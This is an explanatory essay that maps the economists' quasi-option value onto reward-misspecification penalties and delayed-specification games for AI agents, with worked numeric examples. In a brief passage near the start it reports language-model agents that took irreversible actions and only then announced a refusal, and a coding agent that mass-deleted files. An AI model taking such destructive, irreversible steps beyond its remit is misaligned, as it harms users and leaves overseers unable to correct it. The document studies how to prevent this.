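# Translating economic option value into objectives for option-preserving AI agents

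## Irreversible choices and agents that keep options open

Quasi-option value, a measure from environmental economics, is the expected gain from being able to use later information, given that a decision-maker does not take an irreversible step now. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for activities that damage the environment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn how to act from numerical rewards, have since developed seemingly similar penalties that discourage a program from closing off states it could have reached or goals it could have served. Both approaches are based on the idea that people who expect to know more later should be careful about making permanent changes now. The extent of the similarity matters to developers who suspect that the instructions they give AI agents are incomplete.

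### A task that leaves something out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, since the direct route is quicker. The people who set the task cared about the vase but didn't think to mention it, and the damage can't be undone.

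Reinforcement learning has standard terms for such cases. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the direct route takes three moves and the route around the vase takes five.

| Term | Meaning | In the box task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the situation that affects what can happen next | Where the robot and the box are, and whether the vase is intact |
| Action | What the agent does in one time step | Push the box one square ahead |
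| Reward | The number the agent receives after an action | 1 when the box arrives, 0 otherwise |
| Policy | A rule that picks an action in every state | Always push straight ahead |
| Discount factor γ | A number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81 |
| Value of a state | The discounted total of reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, under the best policy unless a text names another | 0.81 at the start |
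| Q-value of an action | The same total if the agent takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards | 0.81 for pushing ahead, 0.66 for starting the detour |

Together with the probabilities that lead from each state and action to the next state, these make up a Markov decision process. Two equations tie the last rows together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

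Here s is the current state, a the action, R the reward, s′ the next state and E the probability-weighted average. With γ = 0.9, delivering the box on the third move is discounted by two steps, to 0.9² = 0.81, and delivering it on the fifth is discounted by four, to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The three-move route has the higher Q-value, so the agent takes it and breaks the vase. Raising γ to 0.996 changes the values to 0.992 and 0.984, but the agent still chooses the faster route, even though the difference is only 0.008.

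Amodei and colleagues argue that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. In the box task, once the box has arrived, the state with an intact vase and the state with a broken one have exactly the same value, because no reward depends on the vase.

Reward misspecification is this gap between the reward function the designers wrote and the one that would express what they want. A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task did not require and that the written reward function does not count. A single known vase is easy to protect, since a penalty of 0.2 for breaking it on the second move lowers the value of the direct route to 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.63, less than that of the detour. But the designers would have to list every possible side effect in advance,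 including shorting out an electrical socket and scraping the walls. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general alternative to such a list. They had reason to think caution would help on average, because the present state of a room already reflects what people like, so a random change to it is more likely to do harm than good. That is plausible for a tidy office but much less so where things are already going wrong.

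### Why a later correction can come too late

Designers notice mistakes and can rewrite a reward function. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats specification as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent computes a policy and follows it, and the designers correct the function before the next round. The agent is judged by the total reward it collects over all the rounds under the correct function, which nobody has written down at the start. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes one round, but if it breaks an expensive machine, the machine is still broken in later rounds, even after the designers correct the reward function.

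A reward function ranks the futures that the agent can still bring about, so rewriting it changes the ranking without adding any futures. Suppose the owner's real objective pays 0.1 for every step on which the vase stands. With γ = 0.9, an intact vase is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If the owner corrects the robot's reward function only after the vase has broken, the robot will maximise the right function over futures that all contain a broken vase, and no policy can recover the loss of 1. If the robot had gone round the vase, the same correction would have come in time to protect it from then on.

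*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the ability to take irreversible actions separates agents from chatbots. A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. The paper adds that in a task of many steps, an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with near-identical ones it should decline. Some language-model agents tested on it took the irreversible action and only then announced that they were refusing, so their correct judgement came too late to prevent it.

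In September 2026, SC Media UK reported a software agent's mass deletion in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (a junction is a folder that points to another folder). Whether such a deletion is irreversible depends on things outside the agent, especially backups. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A message sent to the public fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it. Their experiments also show that restoring an earlier state is not always the same as undoing the damage, because putting back a saved copy of a file can wipe out work that a colleague has added since.

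Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. They placed 333 in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read, and 115 in the highest, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. These proportions are rough, because the labels are drafts and a reviewer's ratings matched them for only 75 of 148 tools. If people who study reversibility disagree this often about what can be undone, designers can't assume that an agent can already tell which actions are reversible.

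### Beliefs that change

An agent that expects to learn needs a way to represent what it does not yet know, and it usually uses probability. A prior is the probability an agent gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards.

Say the robot starts with a prior of 0.3 that the owner values the vase. Owners who value a vase leave a warning note on it 80% of the time; owners who don't still leave one 10% of the time. If the robot finds a note, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of

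(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

If it finds none, the posterior falls to 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09. Before it looks, the robot has a 31% chance of ending at 0.77 and a 69% chance of ending at 0.09, and the weighted average is 0.3 again. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can expect its belief to change, but the average change it expects is always zero.

The gain from looking therefore comes from doing one thing after finding a note and another after finding none, not from a change in the average belief. Economists call this gain the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by choosing after a signal than by choosing without it. Once the robot has broken the vase, the note has no such value, however much it reveals about the owner.

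The literature on AI agents has dealt with two kinds of uncertainty. The robot may be unsure how the world works, for instance whether the vase would survive a fall, or it may be unsure what the objective is, as with the note. Amodei and colleagues suggested using the second kind by giving the agent a prior over many reward functions, weighted so that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Such an agent may avoid large effects on its own.

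### Two literatures, one problem

Economists came to the problem through land use. In 1967 John Krutilla called for public protection of places of natural beauty because markets give nobody an incentive to provide them. According to Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, this directly inspired Arrow and Fisher. Dasgupta illustrates their argument with a forest. A planner can open part of it to mining now, and will learn later whether mining more land pays or the trees are worth more standing. If felled forest could be restored at no cost, today's decision would depend only on today's benefit. If clearing is permanent, that benefit must also cover the expected loss in the situation where the planner will want the trees back. Dasgupta stresses that this holds even if the planner is not averse to risk, as long as clearing is permanent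 and the planner will learn more later.

Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry (1974) proved in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, again even if they are risk-neutral. He called this the irreversibility effect, a term that now refers to the broader claim that decision-makers who expect more information should preserve more flexibility in their present choice.

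Economists have also asked what makes a decision irreversible. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, use the geysers of Yellowstone National Park as an example. A government that protects the geysers can later reverse its decision by repealing the law. If it instead draws off the superheated water to make electricity, the eruptions will eventually stop, and no known technique would restart them. Protecting the geysers therefore keeps both options open, whichever is worth more today.

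Most exploration methods in reinforcement learning assumed that an agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe an ergodic world as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and note that this isn't true for a robot helicopter that has crashed. They restricted the agent to policies under which, if recalled at a random moment, it could get home with at least a chosen probability. One of their examples shows that reversibility depends on what the agent knows. The agent can enter a place that it knows has a way back, but it thinks the upper and lower routes are equally likely to be the right one. Entering is unsafe because the agent may choose the wrong route.

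Moldovan and Abbeel studied an agent that does not know its environment. Four years later, Amodei and colleagues considered an agent whose reward function is wrong, a problem that perfect knowledge of the environment would not fix. Two families of penalties followed. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes this work as a precursor to current research on agents that call software tools.

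The economics of irreversibility and the research on option-preserving agents had little contact. Turner and colleagues' survey of earlier work covered constrained optimisation, safe exploration and the inference of human preferences, but not this economic work. Yet Arrow and Fisher themselves had said that their idea might apply beyond environmental questions, as *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes.

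*Metis AI* (2026) connects quasi-option value to AI design. It argues that expected-value optimisation, the basis of most AI design, systematically underweights quasi-option value because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation. This is true of an agent that plans as though it will never learn anything more, but not of expected-value optimisation in general. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares two decision-makers who both maximise expected value, only one of whom anticipates new information. Quasi-option value is the difference between the values they expect if both preserve, so the one who anticipates new information already takes it into account.

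### What a comparison has to settle

If an agent can clear a wood now or wait, and nobody will learn anything about the wood's worth in the meantime, the quasi-option value of waiting is zero. Yet a penalty for losing the wood might be just as large as it would be if people expected to learn more. It is therefore unclear whether such penalties measure the value of information or add a fixed flexibility premium, regardless of whether useful news is coming. Turner and colleagues say that the number multiplying their penalty can loosely express how wrong the designer thinks the reward function might be. How soon anyone will find out how wrong it is is a separate question that is central to economists.

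A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible objectives and accounts for future updates to them when it plans, so it already counts the benefit of waiting. It may not need a penalty, and adding one could count the same loss twice. But its prior may leave out something its owners care about, as the box task left out the vase, and then the agent's calculation does not protect it.

Last, the irreversibility effect holds for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed, but it can reverse when the amount can vary and benefits are not proportional. Economists have found such cases, called reversal results, in which expecting more information makes the best present choice less cautious. In these cases, a penalty that can only make an agent more cautious would move it away from the best choice. Do the economists' conditions predict where agents with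 such penalties will choose badly?

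## Calculating quasi-option value

The economists' calculation needs only two periods and one yes-or-no decision. For example, an agent managing a wood can clear it now or leave it standing. If it leaves the wood standing, it faces the same choice in the second period, but clearing is irreversible. The agent knows from the start what clearing is worth, but it learns what the standing wood is worth only between the two periods.

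Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) set up the problem in roughly this way. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, later worked out how their result relates to the value of information, and economists now usually name the model after all four.

Its assumptions are fairly strict. The agent maximises its expected total, with no aversion to risk, and its choice is all or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, arrive at an all-or-nothing choice by assuming that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so that developing either all of it or none of it is always best. A planner with a large tract can also divide it into parcels and decide on each separately. According to Fisher and Krutilla, such a planner will develop a smaller share of the whole when more information is coming, provided that each parcel's value doesn't depend on what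 happens to the others. They admit that this condition is less plausible than the other assumptions.

The model also assumes that the agent will learn the same thing whatever it does now. Fisher and Krutilla defend this assumption for wild species, because people discover a plant's medical uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) argues that the assumption fails for energy exploration in a wilderness, since some development is needed to find out whether more would be profitable.

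### The clearing example

Clearing the wood now pays 6 immediately and 10 in the second period. Leaving it standing pays nothing now, and in the second period the wood will be worth either 0 or 24, with equal odds. An agent that waits can still clear in the second period and collect the 10, but it loses the 6. All second-period amounts are discounted to the present.

Clearing now is therefore worth 6 + 10 = 16, whatever the wood would have been worth.

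The value of waiting depends on whether the agent expects to learn anything before it chooses again. If it doesn't, it can only compare averages. Cleared land will be worth 10 and the wood will be worth 12 on average, so the agent plans to keep the wood and expects 12. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) concedes that planning with averages may seem irrational when better information is coming, but says this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" from doing it.

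An agent that knows it will learn the wood's worth can plan to clear it and get 10 if it turns out to be worth 0, and to keep it if it turns out to be worth 24. Waiting is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 24 = 17.

The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 17 − 12 = 5. In general, if D is what developed land will pay in the second period and W is what the standing wood will be worth,

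quasi-option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

The first term is the expected maximum, which is the value of the better option in each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes. The second term is the maximum expectation, which is the higher of the two options' average values.

The difference can't be negative. In every outcome the better of D and W is at least as large as each of them, so its average is at least the larger of E[D] and E[W]. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) is at least as large as its value at the average input.

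A graph of the clearing example shows the inequality. The value of max(10, W) stays at 10 until W reaches 10, then rises one for one with W. A straight line drawn from the graph's height of 10 at W = 0 to its height of 24 at W = 24 is 17 high at the midpoint, W = 12, where the graph is only 12 high. The difference of 5 is the quasi-option value.

This 5 comes entirely from the half of cases in which the agent learns that the wood is worthless and clears it for 10. Learning that the wood is worth 24 adds nothing, because an agent that waits and expects no news will keep the wood anyway. The quasi-option value of leaving this particular wood alone is therefore the value of being able to clear it later.

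### When to act now

The agent can't decide whether to wait from the quasi-option value of 5 alone, because waiting also means giving up the 6 it could get immediately. Traeger builds an exact decision rule from three decision-makers who differ only in what they take into account. In the clearing example, they expect the following totals.

| What the decision-maker takes into account | Clear now | Leave the wood now |
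|---|---|---|
| Clearing now or never | 16 | 12 |
| Clearing now, later or never, with no news coming | 16 | 12 |
| Clearing now, later or never, with news coming | 16 | 17 |

Net present value, the standard measure in cost-benefit analysis, is the value the agent expects from acting now minus the value it expects from never acting. Both values are in the first row, and the difference is 16 − 12 = 4. Because this is positive, an agent using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would choose to clear.

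The simple option value is what someone who leaves the wood now gains from being allowed to clear it later, when no news will come. It equals the second row's figure for leaving the wood minus the first row's. In the clearing example it is zero, because the wood is worth 12 on average and clearing it later yields only 10, so a decision-maker without news would never clear it later. The third row's figure for leaving the wood exceeds the second row's by 5, which is the quasi-option value.

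Traeger's rule is to act now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

The rule follows from comparing the value of waiting with the value of clearing now. The best-informed decision-maker expects 12 from never clearing. Adding the two option values gives what that person expects from waiting, 12 + 0 + 5 = 17. Adding the net present value to the same 12 gives the value of clearing now, 12 + 4 = 16. Since 4 is less than 5, the agent should wait, and it gains 1 by doing so.

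Leaving out the simple option value can lead to the wrong decision. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0, with equal odds. Starting it today has a net present value of −1 + 2 = 1. Starting it one period later without learning the return is worth γ, the discount factor, so the simple option value is γ. If the investor learns the return before starting, they pay the cost only when the return will be 4, and the expected value is ½ × 3γ = 1.5γ. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.5γ. At γ = 0.9, the two option values add up to 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, which is more than 1, so the investor should wait. An investor who compared the net present value of 1 with only the quasi-option value of 0.45 would wrongly start at once, because net present value assumes that a project not started today can't be started later.

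### What learning adds to the whole problem

Economists have sometimes confused the quasi-option value, which is 5 in the clearing example, with the value of information in the whole problem, which is the gain of 1. An agent that expects no news does best to clear and gets 16, while an agent that expects news does best to wait and gets 17. The quasi-option value instead compares two agents that both wait, even though the one that expects no news would do better to clear.

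Changing what clearing pays today separates the two quantities further.

| Clearing pays now | Best choice without news | Best choice with news | Quasi-option value | Gain in the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait, 12 | Wait, 17 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Clear, 16 | Wait, 17 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | Clear, 18 | Clear, 18 | 5 | 0 |

Hanemann proved that when the choice is all or nothing, the quasi-option value is at least as large as the gain from news in the whole problem. Fisher and Hanemann show this case by case. If the agent would wait with or without news, the two quantities are equal. If it would clear in both cases, news is worth nothing to it, but the quasi-option value is still 5 because it measures what learning would be worth if the agent waited. In the middle case, the agent would clear without news but wait with it, so part of the quasi-option value only offsets the loss from giving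 up the option that looked better without news. Graham-Tomasi calculates that part as the expected value, without news, of the agent's preferred choice minus that of waiting. Here it is 16 − 12 = 4, the difference between the quasi-option value of 5 and the gain of 1.

Graham-Tomasi also traces the confusion to Jon Conrad, who in 1980 equated quasi-option value with the expected value of information and gave a numerical example in which they matched. But Conrad had implicitly assumed that the decision-maker would preserve with or without news, as in the first row of the table.

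The terminology can still mislead. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the term as the amount by which the value of waiting exceeds that of the better immediate commitment, either to develop or to preserve for good. By that definition, the quasi-option value in the clearing example is 1. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, from the literature on business investment, is yet another quantity, the net gain from being able to postpone a decision when new information is coming.

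The difference between 5 and 1 matters when correcting an agent that ignores future news. Fisher and Krutilla ask what subsidy for preservation would make such a planner choose as a better-informed one would. In the clearing example, the subsidy is 5 because it has to raise the planner's value of waiting from 12 to 17. A subsidy of 1 would raise it only to 13, and the planner would still clear for 16.

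A subsidy of 5 also leads to the right decision whatever clearing pays today. It raises the planner's threshold for clearing now from 2 to 7, which is also the threshold for the agent that expects to learn. Graham-Tomasi treats the same correction as a tax on development, which is closer in form to the penalties used in reinforcement learning.

A planner who already accounts for information that may arrive later does not need to correct for quasi-option value. The OECD chapter quotes the economist Myrick Freeman and co-authors, who call the calculation redundant in that case.

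### Estimates from real cases

Fisher and Hanemann calculated quasi-option value for a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is a perennial, so a successful hybrid could spare farmers the yearly cost of ploughing and reseeding. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring any benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion a year, and a 90% chance that developing it would, with a best case of $7 billion. The average benefit was much higher for development, at $3.11 billion, than for preservation, at $0.76 billion.

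A planner using those averages would develop the land if development paid any more than preservation today. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so development would have to pay at least that much more than preservation today to be worth starting. In this case, the value comes from preserving the small chance that the wild plant proves worth more than whatever would replace it. Fisher and Hanemann say that some of the inputs are invented, so the result illustrates the calculation more than it estimates the land's value.

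They also propose asking the planner directly how much they would pay for information that arrives before the second decision, assuming nobody develops the land in the meantime. This assumption is essential because otherwise the planner might answer with the value of information in the whole problem, which could be zero.

Few studies have measured quasi-option value in real settings, and their results disagree. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for committing at once instead of waiting a year to learn more, and it came to over 75% of what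 they would pay for the improvement. That figure is shaky because there were only 158 respondents. Still, the two results differ too much to assume a typical size for quasi-option value and apply it to a new problem.

### Four tests for a translation

Anyone who restates quasi-option value for an AI agent needs to check that the new quantity still measures the same thing. Four tests follow from the formula:

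1. The value is zero if no information is coming.
2. The value is zero if nothing is uncertain.
3. The value is zero if no signal could change the choice.
4. The value grows with the stakes.

The table applies each test to the clearing example.

| Version of the example | Clear now | Wait without news | Wait with any news | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 12 | 17 | 5 |
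| Test 1: nobody ever learns the wood's worth in time | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Test 2: the wood will certainly be worth 24 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Test 3: the only news is a survey that is right 55% of the time | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Test 4: every payoff doubles | 32 | 24 | 34 | 10 |

In the first test, clearing is as permanent as before and the wood might still be worth 24. But an agent that waits will learn nothing by the second period, so it should take the 16.

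The second test shows that a zero quasi-option value doesn't mean the agent should clear the wood. If the wood will certainly be worth 24, the agent has nothing to learn, so the gain from learning is zero. An ordinary comparison of 24 with 16 still shows that the wood is worth keeping.

For the third test, suppose the survey is right 55% of the time whether the wood is valuable or worthless. After a favourable result the agent expects the wood to be worth 0.55 × 24 = 13.2, and after an unfavourable one 0.45 × 24 = 10.8. The result changes the agent's belief, but it would keep the wood either way because both figures are above the 10 from clearing. The survey has value only if it is right more than about 58% of the time, because an unfavourable result then makes clearing the better choice. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, proves a similar result for a planner who extracts a resource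 over many periods. The prospect of receiving messages calls for more caution now only if some of the possible messages are good news and others bad, and it changes nothing if they are all good or all bad.

The fourth test depends on how we define the stakes. Doubling every payoff doubles the quasi-option value. Spreading the possible values of the wood further apart, while keeping their average fixed, raises the quasi-option value or leaves it unchanged. For example, the quasi-option value is 2 for a wood worth 6 or 18, and 5 for a wood worth 0 or 24. In 1985 Graham-Tomasi extended this result to the tax on development when a planner can develop any fraction of the land. By 1993 Graham-Tomasi was more careful, noting that a proof about better information does not establish anything about greater risk. The test is therefore safest for all-or-nothing choices.

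Making the wood more valuable can reduce the quasi-option value. If the wood is worth 10 more in both outcomes, it will be worth either 10 or 34, and its average worth rises from 12 to 22. Waiting is now clearly right, but the quasi-option value falls from 5 to zero because no news could make clearing the better choice. Quasi-option value depends on how much would be lost by making the wrong choice in the second period. A charge proportional to the wood's average worth would instead have risen by more than 80%.

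## Restating the problem for an agent that learns its objective later

In the clearing example, one piece of news arrives on time and the agent then has one choice left. Most agents have many choices ahead of them and can't know when their designers will notice that the objective is wrong. Quasi-option value carries over if the designers' correction replaces the news.

Suppose the agent holds a prior over several reward functions, one of which is true. After each action, the designers reveal the true function to the agent with probability p, the arrival rate. Until then the agent learns nothing about its objective, and afterward it follows the best policy for the true function.

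### The value of a state before the news

Attainable utility is the most reward the agent could collect from a given state under a given reward function. A(s) is the average attainable utility from state s across the reward functions in the prior, weighted by their probabilities. Because the best policy can differ for each function, A(s) is the reward the agent expects to collect from s if it is about to be told the true function.

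Let U(s) be the value of s to an agent that has to act there without knowing its objective. It picks an action a and receives R̄(s, a), the reward averaged over the prior. It then reaches a next state s′. With probability p it learns its objective there, and s′ is worth A(s′). Otherwise it knows as little as before, and s′ is worth U(s′). Therefore

U(s) = max over a of { R̄(s, a) + γ · E[p · A(s′) + (1 − p) · U(s′)] }

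U appears on both sides of the equation, so it is recursive. If the problem has a last period, the agent can solve the equation backwards from there. If not, the agent can start from any guess for U and apply the equation repeatedly until its values converge.

### The part that comes from learning

A(s) is not itself a quasi-option value, because a state can have a high attainable utility even when there is nothing to learn. If no news were ever coming, the agent would have to follow the same policy whichever function was true, and it could do no better than maximise the average reward. Call the value of doing so N(s). The remainder is the value of perfect information in that state:

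I(s) = A(s) − N(s)

It can't be negative, for the same reason that an expected maximum is never lower than the maximum expectation. The two states the agent can reach in the clearing example divide up as follows.

| State in the second period | N, without learning | I, from learning | A, average attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Standing | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The 5 is the quasi-option value from the two-period calculation. A matters too, because an agent that considered only I would ignore the ordinary value of the wood. But A and I can move in opposite directions. If the wood is worth 10 more in both outcomes, I falls to zero, as before, while A rises to 22.

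To check the recursion against the clearing example, set p = 1, because the news is certain to come, and γ = 1, because the second-period amounts are already discounted. Then

U(start) = max{6 + 10, 0 + 17} = 17

and the agent waits, as before.

The recursion also applies when the news may not arrive in time. If it arrives in time with probability p, waiting is worth p × 17 + (1 − p) × 12 = 12 + 5p, which exceeds the 16 from clearing only if p is above 0.8. The quasi-option value is 5p, so a fixed charge of 5 for clearing would be correct only if the news were certain to arrive in time.

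With more periods, the agent must also count news that comes later still. The general expression is

quasi-option value of action a = γ · E[p · I(s′) + (1 − p) · (U(s′) − N(s′))]

This is the value of action a to an agent that expects news minus its value to an agent that doesn't. When a is waiting, the difference matches Traeger's two-period definition. The last bracket is the value that later news can still add if none arrives at the next step.

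As an example, give the wood three periods. Clearing pays an extra 6 in the first period, 5 in the second and nothing in the third, and the arrival rate is 0.5. Working backwards:

1. In the third period, a standing wood is worth 17 to an agent that has the news and 12 to one that doesn't.
2. In the second period, an agent without news can clear for 5 + 10 = 15 or wait for ½ × 17 + ½ × 12 = 14.5, so it clears. An agent with news clears a worthless wood for 15 and keeps a valuable one for 24, which averages 19.5.
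3. In the first period, clearing is worth 16 and waiting is worth ½ × 19.5 + ½ × 15 = 17.25.

The agent should therefore wait for one period and then clear if it has heard nothing. Waiting reduces the payment for clearing from 6 to 5, but the chance of news is worth 2.25. In the two-period version with the same arrival rate, it would clear at once.

The general expression passes the four tests for a translation. If p is zero, U equals N everywhere and the quasi-option value is zero. It is also zero if the prior contains only one reward function, or if one policy is best under every reward function in the prior, because A then equals N. Doubling every reward doubles the quasi-option value.

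### Delayed specification as a game

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) model the same situation as an assistance game, in which an assistant tries to maximise a reward function that only the human knows. In their version, the delayed specification game, the human says nothing for a while and then states the whole function in one message. They compare the assistant to a driver without a passenger, who benefits from waiting where many likely customers are within reach.

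Their first theorem covers any distribution of correction times that the agent can't influence. The expected total from a policy is the average reward the agent collects until the correction, plus the discounted average attainable utility of the state it is in when the correction comes. As the expected correction time goes to infinity, the second part vanishes and the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward, as in the economists' case where no new information arrives.

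Their second theorem assumes a constant arrival rate. The agent is still uninformed after i steps with probability (1 − p)^i, so the chance of a correction works like extra discounting. The best policy before the correction is the solution of an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · A(s)

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. This makes the problem much easier to compute. Planning with hidden information is intractable in general, while standard algorithms solve ordinary Markov decision processes efficiently. The agent still has to find A(s), however, which means solving a separate planning problem for each reward function in the prior.

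A constant arrival rate is also a reasonable choice when designers know only how long a correction takes on average, because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond that average. If they expect a correction to take 20 steps, p is 1/20. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) had already used a constant probability that the current task ends and an unknown new one begins. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe that model as roughly the special case of their own in which the prior gives equal weight to every possible goal state.

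Their equation and the recursion for U look different mainly because they define a state's value at different moments. U(s) is the value once the agent knows that no correction has come at this step. The theorem's value is the value just before the agent finds out, so it equals p · A(s) + (1 − p) · U(s). Substituting this into either equation gives the other, and the best policies are the same when 0 < p < 1. At p = 1 the theorem's discount factor is zero, so its formula can't be used to rank the agent's actions, but the recursion for U can.

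Their first theorem also needs care at γ = 1, because they multiply the total by 1 − γ to keep an endless total finite. As γ approaches 1, this factor shrinks to zero any finite reward the agent earned before the correction. An agent that used this form to decide whether to clear the wood would compare only the 17 with the 10, and would wait no matter how much clearing paid today. The two-period check therefore has to use the plain recursion.

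A third result puts the game in a form closer to existing penalties. The agent can maximise the average reward minus a penalty, again with the discount factor (1 − p)γ. The penalty is p/(1 − p) times the average fall in attainable utility compared with a baseline, such as doing nothing from the start. The agent's actions don't change the baseline's value, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect the best policy. A rise in attainable utility reduces the penalty by as much as an equal fall increases it.

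Attainable utility preservation penalizes both increases and decreases in attainable utility, so it does not follow from this result. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing penalty as a solution of the game. Attainable utility already includes N, the ordinary value of a state, so a designer who adds the penalty without lowering the discount factor γ counts part of that value twice.

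### Tests in two grid worlds

The same paper uses the game to score attainable utility preservation in two small grid worlds, where the agent earns reward for standing on a goal square. In Options, it can irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way. In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. One agent maximised only the goal reward. The other's objective also included a penalty, with λ = 0.01, for changing its attainable utility under 20 random reward functions.

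The researchers set the correction at step 10 and used "true" reward functions that neither agent had seen. Each agent's score was the true reward it had collected by step 10 plus the maximum discounted true reward it could still collect. The table gives the penalised agent's score minus the other agent's.

| True reward function | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random functions, mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
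| 1,000 random functions, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1 for the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite: −1 for the goal, 2 for the side effect | −2 | −20 |

The penalised agent did better on 78% of the random functions in Options but only 49% in Damage, and the researchers don't know why. The differences of 472 and 495 are probably so large because of how losses add up over time. With the paper's γ of 0.996, a loss of 2 at every step forever adds up to 500, so avoiding a single accident can account for nearly all of the difference.

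The last row is better evidence that the penalty preserved options. When the true function rewarded the side effect, the penalised agent could still cause it, and lost only the reward it had missed in the first ten steps.

These tests provide little evidence about the theory's finer points. The correction always came at step 10, so the tests don't show how an agent should respond to a higher or lower arrival rate, and no agent in the comparison solved the game exactly. The researchers also tried a variant that penalized increases in the agent's attainable utility and rewarded decreases, the reverse of what their result recommends. This variant followed the same policies as the standard version, so results on these two grids don't distinguish a penalty with the right sign from one with the wrong sign.

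### What the model leaves out

Like the economists' model, the recursion assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when information arrives. This excludes an agent that asks questions or runs experiments, as well as one that moves so far away that its designers can no longer reach it, a danger that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli themselves point out.

Other assistance games do let the agent seek information. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) decides when to ask its user a question by estimating what the answer would be worth. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing the plan in advance. Both agents need a model of how people respond, and an assistant with a poor model may do badly with real users. The agent in the delayed specification game needs no such model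 because the human speaks once, at a random time.

The message must also be complete. This rules out hints, such as the warning note on the vase, and corrections that fix one mistake and leave another. An agent that expects a full answer when only a partial one is coming will wait too often. Suppose the agent will learn about the wood only from a survey that is right 75% of the time. The wood is worth 18 on average after a favourable result, so the agent keeps it, and 6 after an unfavourable one, so the agent clears it for 10. Waiting is worth 14, less than the 16 from clearing now, but an agent that expected perfect information would value waiting at 17 and leave the wood standing. To plan correctly with partial information, the agent would have to track its changing beliefs as well as the state of the world, and the problem would no longer reduce to the second theorem's simple form.

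The averages can mislead if the prior is wrong. If every reward function in the prior assigns the wood no value, both A and N leave out its real worth, and the agent clears the wood at once, however soon the designers would have corrected it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli concede that designers will find the prior hard to specify in practice. They see existing penalties as a way to get policies that don't depend much on the prior, but leave the proof to later work.

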